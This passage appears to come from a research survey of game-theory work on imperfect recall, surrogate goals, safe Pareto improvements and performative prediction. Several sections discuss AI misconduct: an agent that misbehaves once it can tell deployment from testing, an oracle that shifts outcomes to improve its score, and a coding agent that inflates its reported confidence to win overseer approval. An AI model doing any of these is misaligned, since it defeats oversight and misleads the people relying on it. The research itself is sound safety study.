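In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), Berker, Tewolde and colleagues measured how much a player loses by forgetting. They define the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. The driver in the original absentminded driver problem would get 4 with perfect recall instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3. They proved that when a single player follows the best plan, any loss from forgetting comes from absentmindedness, chance events in the game, or both, and they found upper limits on the loss. Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard, even approximately.

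With several players, a better memory can leave everyone worse off. In one of their examples, Alice can use an investment bot that starts with a free trial. Suppose the bot gets 2 for investing her money honestly and 3 for stealing it, but nothing if it tries to steal during the trial. If it can't tell whether the trial is over and behaves honestly with probability *p*, it averages 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*². This is highest when *p* is 1, so the bot is always honest and Alice can trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice would foresee this and refuse to use the bot, and both would lose the gains from honest investment.

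### Testing an agent that can't recognize a test

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, turned this kind of test into a set of benchmark problems. In a simple example, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well. The developer tests it with probability 4/5 before deployment and, if it passes, tests it again with probability 4/5. The agent gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. It can't distinguish tests from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests. If it behaves well with probability *g*, it averages

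$$(10 - 9g)\left(\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{4}{25}g + \tfrac{16}{25}g^2\right).$$

The agent does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth 2 and is a CDT equilibrium, so an agent that reconsiders one action at a time could get stuck misbehaving. More testing makes good behaviour more attractive. If the developer always ran *n* tests, the best *g* would be 10*n*/(9(*n* + 1)) until it reached 1, so nine tests would be enough to make the agent always behave well. These results depend on the agent being unable to recognize a test. Tewolde and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected when they were being tested.

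Other problems in the set concern privacy. For example, an AI system that looks for suitable blood donors may have to forget everyone it finds unsuitable. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to playing Battleship without remembering your misses. They also generated random problems, bringing the total to 61. The largest had about 23 million nodes in its decision tree.

They compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with several methods that look for CDT equilibria. They were mainly interested in regret matching, a family of methods that had helped produce superhuman poker programs. These methods give more probability to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The table includes one of them, RM+.

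| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, a variant of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed to finish on testing problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On the problem with 23 million nodes, gradient descent took over three and a half hours, RM+ took 23 minutes, and AMSGrad took 13 minutes. However, Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad and reported the best, while RM+ has no settings to tune. RM+ is therefore clearly better than plain gradient descent, but its advantages over AMSGrad are mainly convenience and somewhat higher payoffs.

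None of the faster methods guarantees a good plan. On one random problem with 35,000 nodes, RM+ stopped at a payoff of 0.92, although Gurobi had found a plan worth 1.00.

### An old puzzle with a new use

Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. Four years later, J. R. Isbell suggested treating an organization whose members share the same goals but can't communicate freely as one forgetful player. Researchers at FOCAL treat many copies of a program in a similar way. But most game theorists left imperfect recall out of their models. Piccione and Rubinstein thought its importance for economics would remain unproven until someone used it in a model that clearly explained an economic phenomenon.

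FOCAL's papers give a different reason to study forgetful players. People forget unpredictably, which makes them hard to model, but a designer can decide exactly what a program will forget. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Jaan Tallinn's fund supported the 2023 and 2026 papers, and Oesterheld co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 papers. The papers therefore count as adopted work, although the puzzles and much of the mathematics came from economics and philosophy. Halpern and Pass's work is parallel, like the rest of their theory of costly computation, and builds on Halpern's papers from 1997.

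Imperfect recall already has one major practical use. The first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em ignored unimportant details of earlier play, which made the game small enough to analyse. But their designers could choose which details the programs forgot, so that the smaller game stayed manageable. A developer that has to delete private data, or wants an agent to forget its tests, has less choice about what is forgotten.

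FOCAL's papers offer motivation and methods for AI systems that developers copy, reset or test in simulation, but include no trials on deployed systems. The 2026 benchmarks are artificial problems, and the algorithms need the whole decision tree written out, which is impossible for a language model that can produce any text. Tewolde and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for problems too large to write out.

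## Safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate to agents

A designer can choose what an agent cares about as well as what it remembers. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a 2017 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, proposed using this freedom to protect people from threats between AI systems. The designer would give an agent an extra, harmless thing to care about, called a surrogate goal, so that others would threaten that instead of something that matters.

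*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds $100 of negative ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

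Bob could instead build an agent that never gives in to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off and might provoke her. A surrogate goal doesn't hurt her, and Bob doesn't have to judge how strong her position is. But since both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but if Alice didn't notice the surrogate goal, his agent would handle real threats differently from how he wanted.

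### The demand game

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops a general theory that includes surrogate goals as a special case. In its model, people called principals each have an agent play a game for them. The principals look for a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how the game is played that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone. There is no agreed way to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, so the principals don't try. This is an adopted problem, although the National Science Foundation funded the work. Oesterheld began it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the paper thanks Baumann.

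Their main example has two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. Oesterheld and Conitzer use these payoffs, with the row country's first:

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
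| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both commissions will raise armies, since each armed option is better than both unarmed ones whatever the other country does. That leaves the four cells in the top left. In one equilibrium the first country demands and the second refrains, and in another the roles are reversed. If each commission aims for the equilibrium its country prefers, both demand and the countries go to war.

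The parliaments can avoid war by telling their commissions not to raise armies and to treat the outcome in which both demand as worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the top left of the table, so they should bargain as they would have with armies.

| What the commissions would have done with armies | Payoffs | What they do without armies | Payoffs |
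|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | Only the first demands | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | Only the second demands | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 |

The new instructions improve the first row and leave the others unchanged, so the parliaments don't need to know how likely war was to see that they are better off. For example, in the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands a quarter of the time, so war has a 1 in 16 chance and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1.

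Banning armies without changing the commissions' goals would not be safe. Demanding would then be better no matter what the other country did, so both would demand and get 1 each. A country that would otherwise have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2. The false −3 prevents this by giving each commission the same reason to back down as it had before the ban.

Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, which it could do by writing them as a program that reads the other parliament's program. If the other parliament gives different instructions, the first parliament's commission raises an army and demands the desert. The other country then gets at most 0, which is no better than its worst outcome under the agreement.

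Some safe improvements need only one player to change its agent's instructions. Bob, for example, could adopt a surrogate goal without Alice's help. In another example, two robots share a resource, and one is tempted to steal it, so the other wastes effort guarding it. The owner of the tempted robot can forbid stealing and adjust the robot's goals so that the rest of the bargaining stays the same. The owner might do even better by committing to whatever is best for itself and leaving the other side to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people often retaliate against commitments they find unfair, as when they reject low offers in experiments on dividing money.

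### How the proof works

The proof uses what Oesterheld and Conitzer call an outcome correspondence, a statement about which outcomes of one game could go with each outcome of another. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the agents would reach in game *G*. This is unknown, but the principals may still be confident that

$$\Pi(G') \in \Phi(\Pi(G)),$$

where Φ lists, for each outcome of *G*, the outcomes that *G′* might then have. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* exactly when some correspondence of this kind links every outcome only to outcomes that are at least as good for every principal.

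To find correspondences, they make two assumptions. The first is that agents never choose an action that is strictly worse than another action whatever the other agents do, and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play. In the demand game, this removes the unarmed options. The second is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs. This matches the armed options with the unarmed ones under the new instructions. Combining the two steps gives the table of matched outcomes above.

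The second assumption is more doubtful. Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate using context that the payoffs leave out, and a commission might demand the desert more readily when no armies are involved. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This protects the theorem, but fewer real games will then count as the same. Software can satisfy the assumption more easily. Agents would satisfy both assumptions if they simplified every game they faced, looked it up in a book with one entry for each type of game, and followed the book's advice.

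Insisting on safety can also mean giving up a larger average gain. In another of their examples, agents might reach payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4), and a third outcome gives both players 3. If each of the first two outcomes happened half the time, both players would average 2, so they would do better on average by always taking 3. But this isn't a safe improvement, because a player who would have got 4 gets only 3.

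### How hard improvements are to find

To look for a safe improvement, principals can first remove the strictly worse actions, which is quick. They then have to fit the smaller game into the original one so that each outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone. Under the two assumptions, deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, even with two players. In the demand game, each country's two remaining options fit into its original four in 12 ways, so there are only 144 combinations to check. If 20 of a player's 40 actions remained, that player's actions alone would fit in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways.

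The problem becomes easy if the principals can turn each outcome of the agents' game into any lottery over the original outcomes. They can then replace every outcome that could be made better for someone without being made worse for anyone, and leave the others alone. This works whenever the agents might reach such an outcome.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, allowed other assumptions about how agents play. They use a binary constraint structure, in which each game is an unknown with a list of possible outcomes and each assumption is a constraint on a pair of unknowns. One game safely improves on another if its outcome is at least as good in every combination of outcomes that satisfies the constraints. Confirming this means ruling out every counterexample. With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game safely improves on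 another is co-NP-complete, so researchers don't expect an efficient algorithm.

Simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences, run quickly but can miss improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that these rules miss none if the constraints are max-closed, meaning that one can rank each game's outcomes so that whenever a constraint allows *x*₁ with *y*₁ and *x*₂ with *y*₂, it also allows the higher-ranked *x* with the higher-ranked *y*. The two assumptions from the 2022 paper meet this condition, so checking a written-out list of games and correspondences is fast under them. The earlier problem is still hard because there are too many possible instructions to list.

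### Promises that others can check afterwards

Changing an agent's goals only works if others can tell that the goals have changed. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out that checking for such a change requires examining closely how the agent makes decisions, which is impossible when the decision happens in someone's head. They instead studied promises about actions, which others can check by watching what the agent does. Sauerberg had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a visiting scholar at FOCAL, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

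One kind of promise uses a token game, in which the players write down moves that have no effect on their own and then act on the result as agreed. Suppose two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim. If both announce claims, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each. The countries could also let one of them take the whole seaway, which would give it 8 and the other −1. Neither would claim all of it by default, because claiming only part always leaves a country better off.

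In the token game, a payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. If only the first country writes "navy", for example, it should get 5 and the other 2. The countries achieve this with a lottery that gives the first country the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the second country the whole seaway with probability 1/3, since

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(8, -1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 8) = (5, 2).$$

Joint control becomes worth 3.2 to each country. If both write "navy", the formula gives −4, which they can produce with an even lottery between war and joint control. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 here, which doesn't fit their formula.) No country does worse than before, but there is still some chance of war.

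This method doesn't work for the demand game. The outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) are already efficient, so the token game has to leave both unchanged. Any rescaling of payoffs that keeps 2 at 2 and 0 at 0 changes nothing, so war stays at −3. Promises that are easier to check therefore help in fewer games.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) overcomes this limit by letting players pay each other or sell a contract to an outsider. Suppose payoffs in the demand game are like money, and the countries agree that if both write "army, demand", they will share the desert peacefully and each pay an investor 4. Each is left with 1 − 4 = −3, as in a war, so the bargaining doesn't change. The investor pays for the contract in advance. If the investor has a 1 in 16 chance of collecting 8, the contract is worth 0.5, or 0.25 for each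 country. The countries don't have to agree on how likely war was, because only the investor has to estimate it. Such schemes work in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In tests on random games, the new methods produced safe improvements much more often than earlier ones, especially when players could pay each other.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like a real threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

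They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. The third used three separate prompts, one to detect a surrogate threat, one to translate it into the matching real threat, and one to respond to the translation. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse just because the threat is harmless. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

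Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured the difference between a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the real one. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, the three-step method was just behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and it gave usable results with the three-step method on only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

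A surrogate goal should change only how an agent responds to threats, so the tests also included 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step method had little or no effect on test scores, which makes it the best of the four methods overall.

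In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write instructions that made the models' responses more varied and discouraged them from giving in to pointless threats. The study therefore shows that a model can copy its response from one threat to another, at least when the only choices are to give in or refuse. The scenarios had no live opponent, so the study doesn't show that anyone would switch to the harmless threat. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably follow the simple prompt better.

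### Agreeing on an improvement and believing in it

Principals may disagree about which safe improvement to use. Suppose the commissions had another unarmed way to demand the desert, and the first country would get it peacefully if both chose that option. The first country would want this version of the agreement, while the second would want the original. The parliaments would again have to bargain, this time over which version to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever safe improvement the other proposes. Every version prevents the war, so even the country that accepts the other's proposal gains if war was possible without an agreement.

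*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé of the Center on Long-Term Risk, offers a partial solution. In its model, players can submit programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default strategy and a list of acceptable replacements for bad outcomes. If both programs can renegotiate and propose the same replacement, they use it. Otherwise they keep the default.

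In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant may hold out for its own person's favourite, but both can agree in advance to fall back on the third slot. Neither person risks a worse outcome by accepting this, since even the other's favourite slot is worth 1 to them.

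DiGiovanni and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate up to the point where every player gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The proof assumes, among other things, that players are sure nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The result doesn't guarantee anything better than that point, so players can still miss further gains by holding out for different deals.

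Getting others to believe in a surrogate goal is probably the harder problem. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like his agent to ignore her, because the threat can't hurt him. If Alice suspects it will ignore her, she has reason to go back to the negative ads. Bob could show her the agent's code, but he would also have to convince her that he is really using this agent and that she can predict its behaviour from the code. The three-step method may help, because its detection and translation steps are easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model.

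Even an honest surrogate goal can fail if the sides know different things. Baumann noted in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If the ads would cost Alice only $60 because she owns a newspaper, burning $100 is a poor substitute, and she will threaten to run the ads.

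## Scoring predictions that influence their own outcomes

Instead of delegating decisions to an AI system, people could ask it only for forecasts and decide for themselves. They would then need a way to reward honest forecasts. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. A common example comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. The forecaster reports a probability *p* and loses (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

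$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the error in the report. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is largest when *q* is 1/2. Normally the forecaster controls only *p*, so the best report is *q*. If rain has a 70% chance, reporting 70% loses 0.21 on average and reporting 90% loses 0.25.

This reasoning fails if the report changes *q*. Suppose reporting *p* makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*, perhaps because people rush to buy tickets when they hear that a concert will sell out. The only accurate report is 0.6, which has an expected loss of 0.24. Reporting certainty raises the probability to 0.8 and lowers the expected loss to 0.20. The 20-percentage-point error adds 0.04, but the loss from the event's uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The expected loss here is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so reporting a higher probability always reduces it. Computer scientists use the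 term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the probability of what it predicts.

### Markets that advise on a decision

Forecasts can also influence events through a decision maker who relies on them. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best predicted outcome and cancels the bets on the others. In one design, traders take turns changing the current forecast, and each earns the amount by which their change improved the forecast's score.

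In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks A's chance is really 70% and agrees with the forecast for B. If the trader reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the trader instead raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and pays the trader for improving A's forecast. The trader loses nothing by lying about B, because bets on B are void if B isn't hired.

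Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who consults a single expert and always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, gives the expert good incentives. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. An honest expert has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the expert claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes the second, and the expert's accurate forecast for it has an expected loss of only 0.19. Othman and Sandholm also proved a separate impossibility result for markets.

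Chen and colleagues solved this problem by giving every action some chance of being taken and dividing the score by that chance. If the decision maker takes the favoured action 99% of the time and the other 1%, a score for the other action is multiplied by 100. The expert's average loss is then the sum of the losses on both forecasts, whichever action is favoured. An honest expert loses 0.44 in total, and claiming 20% for the first action adds 0.09. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated learning algorithms that pooled their information through a decision market. The market used strictly proper scores, under which any dishonest report does worse than an honest one.

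Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has a positive chance of being chosen. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the possible payout grows without limit. The decision maker must also carry out whichever action is randomly drawn. A manager might accept a small chance of hiring the weaker developer, but nobody should accept even a small chance of a catastrophe. If the decision maker rules out every action that looks catastrophic, an expert can eliminate a good action by predicting that it would end in catastrophe.

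### Paying an expert in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what a decision maker can learn from an expert without randomizing. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the decision maker follows the recommendation. One simple way to get good advice is to give the expert a share in the project. They proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every proper scheme amounts to giving or selling the expert such shares.

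Suppose a share pays 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The decision maker sells fractions of a share at a price that starts at zero and rises steadily to 1 for the last fraction. An expert who expects the recommended action to succeed with probability *m* keeps buying until the price reaches *m*, which reveals *m*. The expert owns *m* shares, has paid *m*²/2 for them, and expects a profit of

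$$m \cdot m - \frac{m^2}{2} = \frac{m^2}{2}.$$

The expert's expected score is 0.125 for the action that succeeds 50% of the time and about 0.03 for the one that succeeds 25% of the time, so the expert recommends the better action. The scheme is equivalent to adding a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier score and halving the total. The bonus makes the rule asymmetric, so Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't exclude it.

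The expert has a strict incentive to reveal which action is best and its expected value, but nothing more about that action. The decision maker can't reward the expert for revealing whether an expected profit of a million dollars is a sure million or an even chance of two million, because any such reward would lead the expert to favour actions with predictable results. For example, suppose the best action leads to ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad one always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast earns 1 for the bad action and 0.1 for the best one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none of them should be able to sell shares in the project short, since they would then profit from its failure.

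A decision maker can learn more from an expert if they know a minimum gap between the values of any two actions, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) assume in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the gap is more than 0.05, the decision maker can pay the expert the project's value plus an accuracy bonus of up to 0.05. The bonus is too small to make recommending a worse action worthwhile, but it gives the expert a reason to report the full forecast for the best action honestly.

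The same conflict affects AI agents that need approval to act. A coding agent might believe its change has an 80% chance of working, while its overseer approves only changes with a reported chance of at least 90%. Reporting 90% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so the agent will exaggerate if approval is worth more than that. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proved that if some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable competence, it can't maximize its helpfulness, the accuracy of its reported confidence and its autonomy all at once. Experiments with three families of open-weight models supported the prediction that agents would exaggerate.

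### Oracles and bank runs

Safety researchers reached the problem through "oracle AI", a proposal to build systems that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012. An oracle's answers still affect what people do, even though it seems safer than an agent that pursues goals in the world. Most later safety work tried to remove this influence, for example by having the oracle predict a world that its answer can't affect.

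*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what an oracle would report if its predictions could still influence the outcome. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson did most of their work on the paper in SERI MATS, an AI safety research mentorship program, where Evan Hubinger mentored both. A third coauthor, Emery Cooper, was at the Center on Long-Term Risk. These ties make the paper a clear case of an adopted problem. The research on decision markets that it cites is parallel work from economics and computer science.

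In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. A report of *p* makes the probability of a run

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because each would make the probability of a bank run equal to the number reported. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, so even an AI that considered only accurate reports would have no reason to prefer 10%, the one that makes a run least likely. An AI that can give any report gets the lowest possible expected loss, 0.054, by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% when a report of 10% would have kept it at 10%.

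Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is only one accurate report and the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also proved that if the relationship between reports and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never accurate. The Brier score shows why. With two possible outcomes, a best report between 0 and 1 has to satisfy

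$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where *f′*(*p*) measures how strongly the event's probability responds to the report. The report is exactly right only if it has no influence at that point or happens to be 50%. If the probability is 0.42 + 0.3*p*, for example, the accurate report is 60%, but the best one is 67.5%, which makes the event 62.25% likely.

By the same reasoning, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the error can't exceed the strongest response multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. A response of 0.3 therefore limits the error to 15 percentage points. In simulations with straight-line relationships, the largest errors reached this limit for responses of up to 0.5. For stronger responses the largest errors were smaller, because the event's probability followed the report more closely.

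Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 948 random relationships with five outcomes. The straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10, and the best report was on average 0.15 away from the accurate one. The limit that depends only on the strength of the response was usually much too high. These results show that large errors can occur without unusual conditions, but because the relationships were invented, they don't show how much influence a real forecaster would have.

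### Better rules for two outcomes

For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. One such rule pays

$$e^{kp}\left(\tfrac{1}{k} + x - p\right),$$

where *x* is again 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. It is strictly proper when forecasts have no influence. When they do, the error at the best report is *f′*(*p*)/*k*. With *k* = 50, the best report in the concert example is 62%, which makes a sell-out 61% likely.

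The drawback is that accuracy affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. With *k* = 50, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI system trained this way might hardly learn to distinguish 45% from 50%. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error at one probability and a few cents for the same error at another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a small enough error has this problem, and that the problem grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

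The rule also makes the forecaster prefer some accurate reports over others. In the bank example, it gives the highest score near the 90% forecast. If the designer instead asked for the probability of no run, the forecaster would report a chance of a run near 10%. Choosing the question this way works only if the designer knows in advance which outcome to encourage.

When a question has three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way a prediction could influence the outcome at a given strength. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to its strength. Most interesting questions have more than two outcomes, so the positive result for two outcomes covers only a narrow class of forecasts.

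### Stability and retraining

In machine learning, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, a crime forecast can change where police patrol, which changes recorded crime. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after accounting for its influence on the data. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

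In the concert example, the optimal report is 100% and the stable one is 60%. A forecaster that starts at 50% and retrains on what happened will report 55%, then 57.5%, then 58.75%, approaching 60%. Machine learning researchers study when such a process converges and how far stable models are from optimal ones, and some later work developed methods for finding the optimum. But Oesterheld and colleagues want the stable report, because under a strictly proper rule a report is stable exactly when it is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues could bring stable and optimal models closer together by adding a penalty term to the loss, but a scoring rule with that term would fail to reward honesty even when forecasts have no influence.

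A forecaster reports honestly if it treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it chooses its report. Regret minimization does this, so it leads to accurate forecasts here, though the same assumption led it to the worse box in the earlier example of an environment that responds to the learner's policy. Prediction markets also produce nearly accurate forecasts if each trader is small, because no single trader can influence the outcome much.

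Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the result can depend on the starting report. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% and retrains drifts down to 10%, where the bank is probably safe. One that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%, where a run is likely. Oesterheld and colleagues think a forecaster that retrains this way could still be safer than one that picks among accurate reports for its own advantage.

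### A separate forecast for each response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, a forecast of 70% or less means no extra care, and 90% die, while a higher forecast means extra care, and 20% die. Repeated retraining would make the forecast alternate between 90% and 20%. The best report under the Brier score is exactly 70%, which has an expected loss of 0.13 and leaves these patients without the care they need.

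The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming extra care is given and one assuming it isn't. The accurate answers are 20% and 90%, and neither depends on what the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues proved that, if one assumes only which variables can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast influences the outcome solely through the condition.

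But conditional forecasts reintroduce the problem with decision markets. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital provides care and the forecaster loses 0.16. If it claims that more than 90% of patients would die even with care, the hospital withholds care and the forecaster loses only 0.09.

Hudson's solution is to score two forecasters by how much each beats the other, so their scores always add up to zero. For each action, the hospital believes whichever forecast is more favourable. Suppose one forecaster claims 95% would die with extra care and the other correctly says 20%. The hospital provides care, and the first forecaster scores (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56, below its rival. If both make the false claim, either can gain 0.56 by telling the truth. Neither benefits from making deaths more predictable, because that lowers both losses equally.

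Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would choose with full information, and that both forecasters are honest about that action and have no incentive to lie about the others. No other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this for all preferences, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works with many options, because the decision maker can keep asking which half contains the best one, which takes ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

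The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knew nothing and always predicted 50%, its Brier loss would always be 0.25, so the other's score would be an ordinary Brier score plus a constant. That other forecaster would again have a reason to manipulate the decision. A decision maker could avoid this by paying one expert for recommending an action, in proportion to how good the result is, and another for accurately predicting the outcome. This would allow the experts to have different information, but the decision maker would have to measure how good the result was. Hudson wants to avoid relying on such a measure, because people's values are hard to specify and an outcome could change what they value or report.

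Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in a decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that let the networks learn from their forecasts' effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts became very accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's payoff stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and payoffs both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum scoring with two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed learned manipulation faster than taking away the reward for it. Hudson had built the opportunity for manipulation into the training, so the experiments are a good test of the remedy but provide little evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice.

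Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one forecaster. The second term in the expected Brier loss, *q*(1 − *q*), rewards a forecaster for making events predictable. If the same forecast applies to several independent cases, the decision maker can estimate that term and subtract it. With two cases, the corrected loss is the product of the two errors, (*p* − *x*₁)(*p* − *x*₂), which averages (*p* − *q*)². In the concert example, the expected loss is now 0 for the honest report of 60% and 0.04 for reporting certainty. This could work for hospital patients or daily traffic, but not for a single election or bank run.

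### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

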